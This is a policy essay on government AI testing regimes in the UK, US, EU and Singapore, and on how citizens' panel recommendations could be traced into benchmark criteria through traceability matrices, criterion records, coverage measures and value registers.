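The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building up its testing team since November 2023. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced models are, chiefly by measuring capabilities that may pose risks. The institute depends on developers' cooperation because no AI law requires them to hand over a model or act on its findings.

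The American counterpart is part of NIST, the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and recently changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also assesses foreign models and checks them for hidden back doors. None of the listed tasks covers whether a chatbot treats people fairly or gives sound health advice.

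The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers because it enforces a law, the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has recently been using the mildest of these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. It also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify companies' evaluation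 results.

Singapore's AI Verify, which a government agency launched in 2022, is a testing framework with free software that companies use to test their own systems. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, transparency and human oversight, which are much closer to what citizens' panels discuss. But it is voluntary and has no pass mark.

| Regime | What is tested | Legal basis | Who writes the criteria | What the public sees | After a bad result |
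|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mainly dangerous capabilities | Developers' cooperation | The institute, sometimes with outsiders | Selected findings, research and software | The institute can warn the developer and ministers |
| CAISSI | Mainly security risks, and foreign models | Voluntary agreements | The centre and its partners | Guidance and some assessments | The centre can't block a release |
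| Classified US testing | Cyber capabilities | Executive order of June 2026 | Security officials | The order, but not the tests | Formally nothing, though companies may feel pressure |
| EU AI Office | Compliance and systemic risks | AI Act | Legislators set the duties; companies choose many of the tests | The law, the code of practice and guidance | Orders, withdrawal or fines |
| AI Verify | A company's own system | None; voluntary | The Singaporean government, with industry | The framework and software | The company decides |

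### The classified American tests

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

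Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

Officials finished the details of the White House testing framework in August. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the finished version was still unpublished in September, and the administration was still withholding it in early November. Companies whose models may face the tests could therefore comment on the rules, but the public could not. This isn't evidence that the companies weakened the rules, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

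Officials also reportedly told CAISI, as it was then called, to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

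The halt was not total. NIST's news list for the centre includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report.

Analysts disagree about the consequences of a bad result. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. But in the same month the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (the ban ended on 1 July), which the Brennan Center (2026) saw as a possible preview of how the order would work. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. If so, a secret threshold can delay a product without the public knowing what level of danger it represents.

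### How experts built a chemistry benchmark

An unclassified test shows more clearly which decisions officials and experts make. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the testing company Scale AI developed with the American centre. The government picked chemistry as the subject. Experts then put together 600 questions, which evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask them.

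Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer when the risk was low and the benefit high, but they found no such pattern.

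Hardly anyone would object to that expectation. The difficult questions are those where both the risk and the benefit are high. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to purify a certain compound, and five of them want to hurt somebody. Refusing to answer would deny help to 9,995 students and chemists, though some will find the answer in a textbook, while answering may help the other five. Chemists can estimate how much the answer would help those five, but whether preventing that help justifies refusing everyone else is a value judgement. A citizens' panel could debate it from a description of the kinds of question, without reading any real ones.

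### What has to stay secret

Testers have good reasons to keep the questions themselves secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they get better at the test without getting better at the task. Attackers could also learn from questions about weapons if the correct answers were included. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help them too, at least until the developer has fixed those safeguards. Where testing is voluntary, developers will share less if their trade secrets leak.

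These reasons apply much less to other parts of a test.

| Part of the test | Danger of publishing it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and model answers | Developers train on them; attackers learn from them | The number of questions on each topic and a few harmless examples |
| Ways around the safeguards | Attackers copy them | A description, once the developer has fixed the problem |
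| Risk categories | Very little | The full list |
| Tolerated level of risk | Developers may aim just below it | The limit and the reasons for it |
| Results | A bad result may attract attackers to a model | A result for each category, with its margin of error |

DualChem already shows that some of this is possible, since Scale disclosed the subject, the number of questions, typical scores and the main weakness it found. EU law is more open. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American process with the AI Act's public criteria for sorting systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, the newest of which covers apps that make fake nude images of people. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than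 10²⁵ calculations, a public threshold that anyone can argue is too high or too low.

American developers can ask whether a model is covered, so a developer that asks about several models can learn roughly where a secret threshold is. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold from the public more effectively than from the companies it applies to. This weakens the best argument for secrecy, which is that a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to land just under it.

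The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. A published limit and a one-line result would not provide full verification, but they would let a legislator ask why a model that exceeded the limit for chemical risks went on sale.

Citizens would have to word such a limit carefully. Evaluators often measure "uplift", which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. They might give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. Suppose 12 of 100 people succeed without the model and 18 of 100 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have made no difference.

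A panel that had demanded "no measurable uplift" would have to pass this model. Worse, a developer could make passing easier by recruiting fewer people. With about 2,400 people in each group, the margin of error would shrink to 2 points, and the same uplift of 6 would clearly exceed a limit of 3. Few laboratories could afford a study that large. The panel should therefore set a numerical limit and say whether a model passes or fails when the study is inconclusive.

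### Commenting on testing guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for running uplift tests. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the centre now uses in place of AI.) A panel, or a group acting for it, might propose that evaluators state the tolerated level of uplift before the study begins, name whoever chose it and report the margin of error. A demand to ban a product would probably fail, because the guidance concerns how to run the tests.

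In an earlier consultation, in January 2026, the centre asked for views on guidance for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* encouraged all stakeholders to respond but named technical staff as the main audience. It asked which practices were missing or unclear, and when benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of evaluation. A citizens' panel could help answer the last question but would need help with the others.

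The centre did not plan to publish the replies, so the public can't easily see who asked for which change. The chairs of the EU's code of practice were more open, at least in their second draft. Commenters can still publish their own replies. Commenters from Princeton University, for example, went through the draft practice by practice and argued that evaluators should set out to measure an AI agent's reliability as well as its accuracy. An editor can use precise comments like these more easily than a general appeal for trustworthy AI.

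The European Commission also has a consultation open until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that it concerns a template for the fundamental rights assessments that certain users of high-risk AI must complete before they start using it. The template is a form for organisations rather than a test of a model, but it may be the better place for a recommendation about how a public body uses AI.

### The AI Act's Advisory Forum

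The EU also has a permanent body for outside advice, the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints the forum's members from industry, small companies, universities and civil society, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards organisations, have permanent seats.

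The forum first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names the co-chair for non-commercial views as Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had criticised the third draft of the code of practice. The other co-chair comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. The AI Office also presented topics it may want advice on, and members met in small groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

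AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, would be a good topic for a citizens' panel. The Swiss assembly wanted to limit dependency on AI but did not say how much dependency is too much. If a panel decided that, a forum member could take its answer to the AI Office while the subject is still open.

The forum could also bring a recommendation into the standards process early, because the AI Act requires the Commission to consult the forum when preparing a request for standards. But its members represent organisations and specialist knowledge, and no seat is reserved for people chosen by lot, so a panel would have to persuade a member to argue for its recommendation. Members can only advise, and the Commission could still decline the advice.

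### Submitting a test to Inspect Evals

A panel with technical help could instead build a test and make it available to everyone. Inspect Evals is an open collection of tests that AISI set up with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire describes its contents as community contributions in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. The tests run on Inspect, free software that AISI also uses for many of its own tests of advanced models, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Officials who wanted to try a panel's test would therefore already have the software to run it.

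The collection became hard to manage as it grew. In July 2025, when it had just over 70 tests, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive described quality control as a challenge in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. It now has more than 120. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that checking every submission thoroughly took too much effort, so since 8 May 2026 contributors have kept new tests on their own pages and added only an entry to a register.

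To register the invented health test, a programmer would write it with Inspect and put the code in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The entry would describe the test and point to one exact version of the code, so that later edits couldn't change the test unnoticed. Automatic checks then confirm that the entry is complete, and Anthropic's model Claude checks whether the test can run, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Claude therefore helps to screen tests that people may use on Anthropic's own models, although the human maintainers can overrule it.

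The Inspect Evals guide recommends reading its advice on validity and scoring, but a test can be listed without following it, and no one asks who chose the criteria. A test based on four days of deliberation would be listed on the same terms as one that a student wrote in a weekend. The repository is also public, so developers could train on the 200 health prompts. The panel could register half of the prompts and give the rest privately to a testing body.

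*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a project of India's IT ministry, describes six benchmarks built for submission to the register. One adapts BBQ, the American test for stereotypes, by adding caste, region and other divisions that matter in India. Another covers Aadhaar, the national identity system, and similar public services. It penalises a model for explaining how to fake an identity check and also for refusing to explain how to enrol. The team consulted native speakers, but the paper does not mention a citizens' panel.

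The software is much more developed than the evidence. In the pilot, the team gave five models only five items per task. All five models refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety test, but a perfect score on five items is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 57%. The only statistically significant gap between the best and worst model was on public services, where two models got all five items right and another got one. The two leading models each score 80% on a combined fairness index in the summary, but 83.1% and 76.6% in the results table. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models tested, was also the judge for the questions on Indian culture.

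The team acknowledges that the sample is small and recommends at least 50 items per task. None of these weaknesses would necessarily keep the project out of the register, because entry depends mostly on whether other people can find and run a test.

Registration doesn't mean that AISI will use a test, either. There are better precedents for official adoption. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what outsiders and staff must provide for a test to join AISI's own collection on autonomous systems. In 2024 and 2025 AISI also ran a bounty scheme, in which outsiders proposed tests and the successful applicants built them with feedback from the institute. A similar scheme for criteria from citizens' panels would need few new procedures, but AISI would have to want tests on the subjects those criteria cover.

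### Germany's MÖVE benchmark

German officials have had more say in a benchmark than the public has had in any of these schemes. The Bundesdruckerei, the federal government's printing and identity-document company, built MÖVE to test language models for public administration. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 models on ten German-language datasets. It tested how well the models summarise documents, answer questions about a text and identify its topics. It also assessed false statements, energy use, openness about how the developer built the model, knowledge of party positions and agreement with the values of the German constitution.

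The team held feedback sessions with ministries and other public institutions, and took part in more than 20 events for practitioners. It used what it heard to revise the criteria, the structure and how it reports results. MÖVE is meant to serve four groups, including "broader civil society", but Dalerci and colleagues describe consultation only with officials and practitioners. Citizens can read the results online, which helps with oversight but gives them no part in choosing what to measure.

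Researchers often give AI models political questionnaires made for people, and many report a left-liberal slant. Dalerci and colleagues note that such results depend heavily on the wording and language of the questions, so for one criterion they chose constitutional values, which don't belong to any party. An official could reasonably argue that a constitution has more democratic legitimacy than a group of forty people.

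But a constitution doesn't determine how many false statements are tolerable in a summary, or how much accuracy an office should give up to save energy. These choices matter because no model came first on every measure, so whoever weighs the results decides which model ranks first overall, as in Amsterdam.

### Buying as a substitute for a law

A benchmark like MÖVE has no legal force, but a government can give it some by refusing to buy models that do badly on it. Dalerci and colleagues observe that German authorities often choose a model because of media coverage or the country it comes from. A ministry could instead set a minimum score in its call for bids, test the models offered and reject those that fall short. The contract could allow the ministry to retest the model after every update and end the agreement if the score drops.

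A government can set conditions on the AI models it buys without parliament passing an AI law, and a developer that dislikes a condition can sell to other customers. The US president's July 2025 order on "Unbiased AI Principles" already sets such conditions for models that federal agencies buy. The centre at NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation at the buying stage for USAi, a government AI platform. If a citizens' criterion became part of such an evaluation, it could affect many contracts at once.

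The required score should be a minimum, not one factor in a total, because otherwise a supplier could make up for a dishonest model with a low price.

Governments have limited influence over AI developers through purchasing. A company could meet a government's requirements only in the version it sells to that government. A small town has little influence over a large developer unless it buys jointly with others. A new government can also remove requirements from the purchasing rules as easily as the previous one added them, without a vote in parliament.

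### What a new regulator could change

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, and strong sanctions. The committee found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation, and that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

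A regulator of this kind would probably set or approve test criteria that cover more than security. The committee is concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, which are closer than security to what citizens' panels discuss. Its evidence came from academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and other specialists. If the government introduces a bill, Parliament could require the regulator to consult a citizens' panel before deciding how much unequal treatment a system may show. Otherwise the regulator's staff would make that decision.

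If Just Security's reading is right, a US agency that wanted to make tests compulsory for all developers would need authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. The choice of agency would matter a great deal, because the NSA would naturally concentrate on cyberattacks and keep its criteria secret, while a civilian regulator could hold public hearings on its criteria.

### An official test close to a public demand

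None of the official material discussed here describes a test criterion that came from a citizens' panel, and no documented case is known in Britain, the United States, the EU or Singapore. A classified test could include such a criterion, but outsiders could not confirm it.

One British test comes close to something the public has asked for. In June 2026 UK AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. Most respondents to the Swiss survey wanted AI systems always to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The institute based its questions on how real users probe a system's identity, but that does not explain who decided that disclosure matters. It did not need a panel for that idea, since the AI Act already contains a similar duty.

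The Swiss wording is also stricter. A chatbot that says it is a machine whenever someone asks could do very well on RealityTest and still fail to correct a user who mistakes it for a person but never asks.

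## Recording the path from recommendation to test

Outsiders can't easily find out why RealityTest focuses on users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The institute may have had a good reason to leave out users who never ask, or it may not have thought of them. A written record of how each recommendation led to its tests would answer such questions. Software engineers call this traceability and have tried to maintain it for decades, with mixed success.

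### Forwards and backwards

Forward traceability lets a citizen who voted for a recommendation find the tests that check it, and reveals any recommendations that never became tests. With backward traceability, somebody puzzled by a test question can find the recommendation behind it. This also exposes tests that aren't based on any recommendation.

*An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) examines how software teams trace requirements in practice, drawing on studies involving more than 100 practitioners. It divides the trail at the requirements specification, the document that describes what programmers should build. After the specification, engineers link requirements to later documents and code. The earlier links lead back to meetings, interviews and the people the requirements came from. Most of the problems that people attributed to poor traceability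 came from this earlier part of the trail.

For a citizens' recommendation, the written rubric serves as the specification. Linking the rubric back to what forty people meant is much harder than linking it to its 200 prompts, which is clerical work. The saree rubric failed at this step because nobody had written down what participants meant by "heavy embellishments".

Gotel and Finkelstein argue in *Contribution structures* (1995) that traceability problems persist largely because people lose track of who was behind a requirement. They propose recording who contributed to each item and in what capacity, and report an industrial case study of the idea in *Extended requirements traceability* (1997). Panels should also record capacity. In Liverpool, the members wanted the principles but the chair grouped them, so questions about what a principle was meant to achieve should go to the members,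 and questions about why two principles were combined should go to the chair.

Engineers often record the links in a traceability matrix, a table with requirements down the side and tests across the top. The matrix below uses the invented health assistant. It adds a second invented recommendation, that the company should never sell users' questions to advertisers, and a set of medical exam questions that the evaluator happened to have. Each filled cell names the criterion that connects the recommendation to the test.

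| Recommendation | Weak evidence prompts | Missing facts prompts | Settled answer prompts | Urgent problem prompts | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say when it is unsure" | Admits uncertainty | Admits uncertainty | Does not hedge | Does not hedge | |
| "Point to a professional" | Names a source | Names a source | | Names a source | |
| "Never sell users' questions" | | | | | |

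The empty row is a recommendation without a test, which is reasonable here because finding out what a company sells takes an audit of its records. The empty column is a test without a recommendation. The exam questions may still be useful, for instance to check whether the assistant knows enough medicine for the other results to be informative, but the evaluator should tell readers that the panel did not ask for these questions.

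A matrix shows only that somebody has claimed a link. An evaluator could connect "point to a professional" to a prompt about football, and the cell would look the same as one for a valid link. To judge the link, a reader needs the wording, reasoning and history behind it.

### How medicine does it

The closest working precedent comes from drug trials. No blood test can measure how tired a patient feels, so a company that wants to claim its drug reduces fatigue has to ask patients, usually with a questionnaire called a patient-reported outcome measure. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what companies may claim on a drug's label, issued guidance on what it would look for in these questionnaires.

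Developers interview patients until further interviews produce nothing new. They turn what they hear into draft questions, then ask other patients what they think each question means. In an invented example, a patient might say "by noon I'm running on empty", and the developer might write "How often were you too tired to finish what you had planned?" If patients with young children read this as a question about being busy, the developer rewrites it.

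The FDA asked developers to document this history, including how they derived each item from what patients said and why they changed or dropped items. A table called an item-tracking matrix can show which items remained after each round. Developers often change an item because patients find it irrelevant, misunderstand it, or nearly all give the same answer.

Much of this would work for AI criteria. An evaluator can keep the original words next to each test item, show drafts to the people who supplied the words, and give a reason for every deletion.

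The comparison has other limits. Patients are the best authorities on their own fatigue, but panel members are judging how an assistant ought to behave. They may disagree even when they understand each other, so interviewing more people won't reveal the correct amount of hedging. The record for an AI test therefore needs to include votes and dissent, which are mostly unnecessary for a fatigue questionnaire.

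Not all the medical reasons for dropping items apply to AI tests. A question that every patient answers the same way can be dropped because it doesn't distinguish between patients. But if every current model passes a test about chest pain, the panel may still want to keep it, because next year's model could fail. Publication is also riskier for AI tests because developers can train a model on published prompts, whereas patients can read a questionnaire in advance without spoiling it.

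The largest difference is that drug companies have a strong reason to keep good records, since the FDA can refuse the label claim they want. Nobody currently rejects an AI benchmark when its developers can't say where the criteria came from.

### A record for each criterion

A record for AI criteria needs about eleven fields. The table shows them for two criteria from the health example, one the evaluator changed and one she dropped. The panel has forty members, and all votes, dates and results are invented.

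| Field | Changed: names a suitable human source | Dropped: states its own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | "...point to a professional" | "...say when it is unsure" |
| Vote and dissent | 33 for, 5 against, 2 abstentions; opponents feared that referrals would overload surgeries | Same vote; six supporters wanted the assistant to admit its own doubts |
| Interpretation | A referral is due when the answer is uncertain or the problem needs examination or treatment | "Unsure" refers to the assistant's own confidence |
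| Criterion | Version 1: the reply mentions a professional. Version 2: the reply names a person or service that fits the problem and its urgency | The reply states how confident the assistant is |
| Test items | 140 prompts, 40 of them urgent | None |
| Scoring method | Two clinicians mark every reply | None |
| Pass mark | At least 126 of 140, including at least 38 of the 40 urgent prompts; set by the panel on 1 February | None |
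| Author of the change | The evaluator, by name | The evaluator, by name |
| Reason | In a pilot, "see a professional" passed as a reply to chest pain | "We can't observe a model's confidence" |
| Version and date | Version 2, 14 March; replaces version 1, 2 February | Dropped on 2 February, before version 1 |
| Result | Version 1: 138 of 140, all 40 urgent prompts correct, pass. Version 2, same replies: 129 of 140, 36 urgent prompts correct, fail | Not tested |

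The changed criterion shows why it helps to score the same replies under both versions. Under the new wording, the assistant passed on nine fewer replies and its overall result changed from pass to fail, so nobody can reasonably accuse the evaluator of weakening the test. If the score had risen instead, readers would know to examine the reason for the change closely. The date the pass mark was set also matters, because a panel or an evaluator who has already seen a score of 129 may be tempted to settle on 125.

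Six members wanted the dropped criterion, but the evaluator chose the other meaning of "unsure". Without a record, someone who read only the finished rubric would not know that there had been a choice. If the reason is recorded, a statistician could object that it is weak, because an evaluator can ask the assistant to attach a percentage to each answer and then check whether the answers it gives at 80% are right about 80% of the time. The next version of the test could include this check.

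The rule against hedging came from the evaluator, so it needs a third kind of entry. The field for the original wording should be blank, and a note should say that the evaluator added the criterion and how the members responded when she asked them. Inventing a quotation from the panel, or stretching a real one, would be worse than leaving the field blank.

The record should identify officials and evaluators by name, or at least by job title, so that people know whom to ask. Instead of naming panel members, it can give vote counts and short summaries of their arguments, because someone who worries about losing a job or upsetting neighbours may otherwise keep a minority view private.

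### Measuring what got through

With a complete set of records, anyone can calculate what share of a panel's recommendations have tests. Suppose another panel makes 24 recommendations. The evaluator judges that 10 of them can be tested on a model, and 6 of those 10 have tests. Tests then cover 25% of all the recommendations and 60% of the testable ones.

Both figures are correct, and an institution will naturally prefer to advertise the second. It is also easy to improve without doing any work:

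| Recommendations called testable | Recommendations with tests | Share of all 24 | Share of the testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 25% | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | 6 | 25% | 100% |

In the last row, the evaluator reaches perfect coverage without writing any new prompts by classifying all four untested recommendations as untestable. She may be right about some of them, but readers can judge only if she publishes each recommendation's classification, the reason for it, and the name of whoever decided. Two people could also classify the recommendations independently and report where they disagreed.

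Coverage of the whole list is harder to manipulate, but it penalizes evaluators for omitting proposals that no model test can check. Of the Swiss assembly's 19 proposals, only authors' right to refuse the use of their work is even partly testable on a model. A single test of that right would raise coverage of the testable proposals from 0% to 100%, and coverage of the whole list from 0% to about 5%.

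A second measure works back from test items to their sources and gives the share of items with no recorded source. If the panel's benchmark has 120 test items and 30 have no recorded source, 25% are unsourced. Some of the 30 may be sensible additions, such as questions that check basic medical knowledge. The evaluator can then record herself as their source and explain their purpose, which lowers the unsourced share. The share that comes from the panel should not change, so it is better to report the two shares separately.

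Neither measure captures the quality of the prompts. A recommendation counts as covered if it has a single weak prompt, and the coverage figure would be the same if one evaluator wrote fifty excellent prompts for it.

### What today's formats leave out

Evaluators wouldn't have to build all of this from nothing, since several public formats already keep parts of it.

Weval, CIP's platform for community-written tests, comes closest to recording this path. Each test is a text file that lists the prompts, the criteria for a good reply and, optionally, the author, the sources and the models that judge the replies. An author can attach a citation to a single criterion. One example in the instructions links a point about financial advice to the US law it comes from, and someone helping a panel could cite the panel's recommendation 7 in the same way. The files are on GitHub, which keeps every earlier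 version and identifies the account that made each change.

Some details can still make it hard to trace a test back to its recommendation. If an author doesn't name a prompt, Weval derives an identifier from its text, so correcting a typo produces a new identifier and the old results no longer match. Criteria count equally unless the author sets weights, so the score can include a value judgement that nobody made deliberately. GitHub shows that somebody deleted a line, but the reason is recorded only if that person chose to explain it. The format has no field for votes, dissent or dropped criteria.

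*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers the other end of the chain, the test results. Its format records who ran a test, on which model, with which settings, and what the score means. These details matter because the same test can produce different scores. Different testers reported 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark because they had run it with different software. The collection keeps conflicting results like these side by side. Contributors must publish a correction rather than quietly alter an accepted record.

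The format has no field for where a criterion came from, and the rules for adding fields are demanding. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if some existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and others were likely to be able to supply it. Public origin would probably fail the last condition, because so few tests have a public origin to report. But an evaluator could already link to a panel's records in the format's catch-all field for additional details.

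*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines that collection with descriptions of benchmarks to try to make results understandable. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a long checklist, and several of its items would reveal that a citizens' panel was involved. The checklist covers whom the designers consulted, what ethical assumptions they made, where the test items came from and whether people dispute the interpretation.

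The cards themselves cover much less. Reuel and colleagues left out most decisions about process because they thought requiring evaluators to add unpublished information would discourage them from using the cards. An evaluator might mention a panel in a free-text field about a benchmark's goal or data, but the cards have no field for public origin, votes or dissent.

| | Weval | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
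|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Defining a test | Storing results | Explaining benchmarks and results |
| Source of a criterion | Optional citation for each criterion | No dedicated field | No dedicated field; the checklist asks who was consulted |
| Votes and dissent | No field | No field | No field; the checklist asks about disputed interpretations |
| Changes | Full file history, reasons optional | Published corrections to results | The checklist asks for a change log |
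| Dropped criteria | Visible only in old versions of the file | No field | No field |

Their worry about putting people off seems justified. When Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against 28 fields, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information, or about three fields. None had an entry for a plan registered in advance. Some of the gap may come from how the information was collected, because only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching description that the system could use. Still, adding eleven fields to a form that people already leave mostly empty is unlikely to achieve much.

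A better approach would be to keep the panel's record as a separate public document and link to it from all three formats. The evaluator then fills in the record only once, and the panel's votes stay linked to the test even when someone else publishes the scores.

### Montréal's value register

None of these formats has a proper place for disagreement. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) proposes one, based on two projects with community organisations in Montréal. Both projects concern AI and public space, including models that score streets from photographs.

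In the first project, 28 residents gave more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming. The team grouped these into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. It recorded which descriptions went into which criterion, which created the kind of backward trail that Gotel and Finkelstein found missing in industry. A resident who had talked about broken pavements could find out which criterion included that remark.

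The second project used residents' judgements to adjust a model that generates pictures of public spaces. Residents then compared pictures from the adjusted and original models 2,100 times, preferring the adjusted model 700 times, the original 300 times, and neither 1,100 times. A city could truthfully announce that residents preferred the adjusted model in 70% of the comparisons where they made a choice, or in 33% of all comparisons. The 70% figure leaves out the "neither" answers, which were the most common. Mushkani treats these neutral answers as information, though some may come from tired participants or from pictures that looked alike.

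The value register is meant to stop such results from disappearing. It is a dated, numbered document that gives each criterion one of three labels. Criteria are "benchmarkable" if people agree on them well enough to score them. "Contested" criteria stay in the register, but the city reports them separately for different groups instead of averaging across groups. The third label is for criteria that the evidence can't capture. For example, street photographs don't show whether people get harassed on the street.

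A disagreement log goes with the register. For each dispute, it records the opposing positions, the evidence people cited, what they failed to resolve and why, and who has to do what next. A standing group of residents would update the register and could recommend that the city pause a system.

For the health assistant, "names a suitable human source" would probably be labeled benchmarkable and "does not hedge" contested. A wish that the assistant not weaken people's trust in their own doctor would get the third label, because that effect can't be seen in single replies. The labels would also improve the coverage figures. An evaluator who calls a recommendation untestable would have to say whether people disagree about it or the test can't detect it, and these problems have different remedies.

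The log would still be needed after good deliberation. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) reports that structured discussion brought participants closer on some criteria but left other disagreements unresolved. They agreed more about things they could see in a picture than about social qualities such as inclusivity.

The register and the log are templates, and Mushkani's street redesign is an illustration of how they could work. The Montréal projects recruited participants through community organisations, not by lottery. The projects therefore support the case for recording disagreement, but they don't show that a city would keep the register up to date or act on it.

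### Cost, secrecy and faithful records of mistakes

Writing the records takes little time compared with the assembly itself. Ten testable recommendations with three criteria each would need 30 records. At half an hour per record, one person would need 15 hours, or about two working days, while a four-day assembly of forty people takes 160 person-days. Keeping the records up to date is the bigger problem, because every change to a test requires another entry, and engineers who maintain such links by hand find it slow and make mistakes.

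Software can fill in some of the fields later, including the version, the author of an edit and the result. It can't recover votes that nobody counted or reasons that people gave only in conversation. An organiser with little money should therefore make sure to record the original wording, the votes, the dissent and the reasons before the participants leave.

A detailed record can also make the evidence look more exact than it is. In Montréal's street project, a model predicted residents' ratings of new images very closely (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the ratings came from only 12 people. The model may have learned those people's tastes well but be of little use for predicting everyone else's. Small numbers also make coverage percentages unstable. If 6 of 10 testable recommendations are covered, reclassifying one of the other four as untestable raises coverage from 60% to 67%,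 so it is more honest to write "6 of 10" than to give a percentage alone.

A public record can't quote secret test items without revealing them. The checklist by Reuel and colleagues mentions one partial solution, a cryptographic commitment. The evaluator runs the file of secret prompts through a program that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and publishes only the hash. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different hash, so an auditor who later gets access to the prompts can confirm that they are the ones the evaluator committed to. The evaluator should add some random text to the file before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash.

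A hash proves that the file hasn't changed, but somebody still has to read the prompts to check that they match the recommendation. One or two panel members could do so under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict. For tests about biological weapons, even this may be too risky, in which case a specialist with security clearance would have to do it.

The hardest objection is that every field can be complete and accurate while the test measures the wrong thing. If most members had used "unsure" to mean the assistant's own doubts, the file on the health test would accurately document a test that misinterpreted their recommendation. The file might even do harm, because a well-kept record looks trustworthy and discourages people from asking basic questions.

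To check a translated medical questionnaire, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back, and the team compares the result with the original. An evaluator could similarly give the finished criteria and prompts to someone who has never read the recommendation and ask them to infer what the panel wanted. If that person writes "the assistant should say when doctors don't know the answer", the six members who wanted the assistant to admit its own doubts will see that the criteria and prompts no longer reflect their point. They can then use the record to find out who made that choice and when, although nobody has to reconsider it.

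## Making institutions answer for what they did with the recommendations

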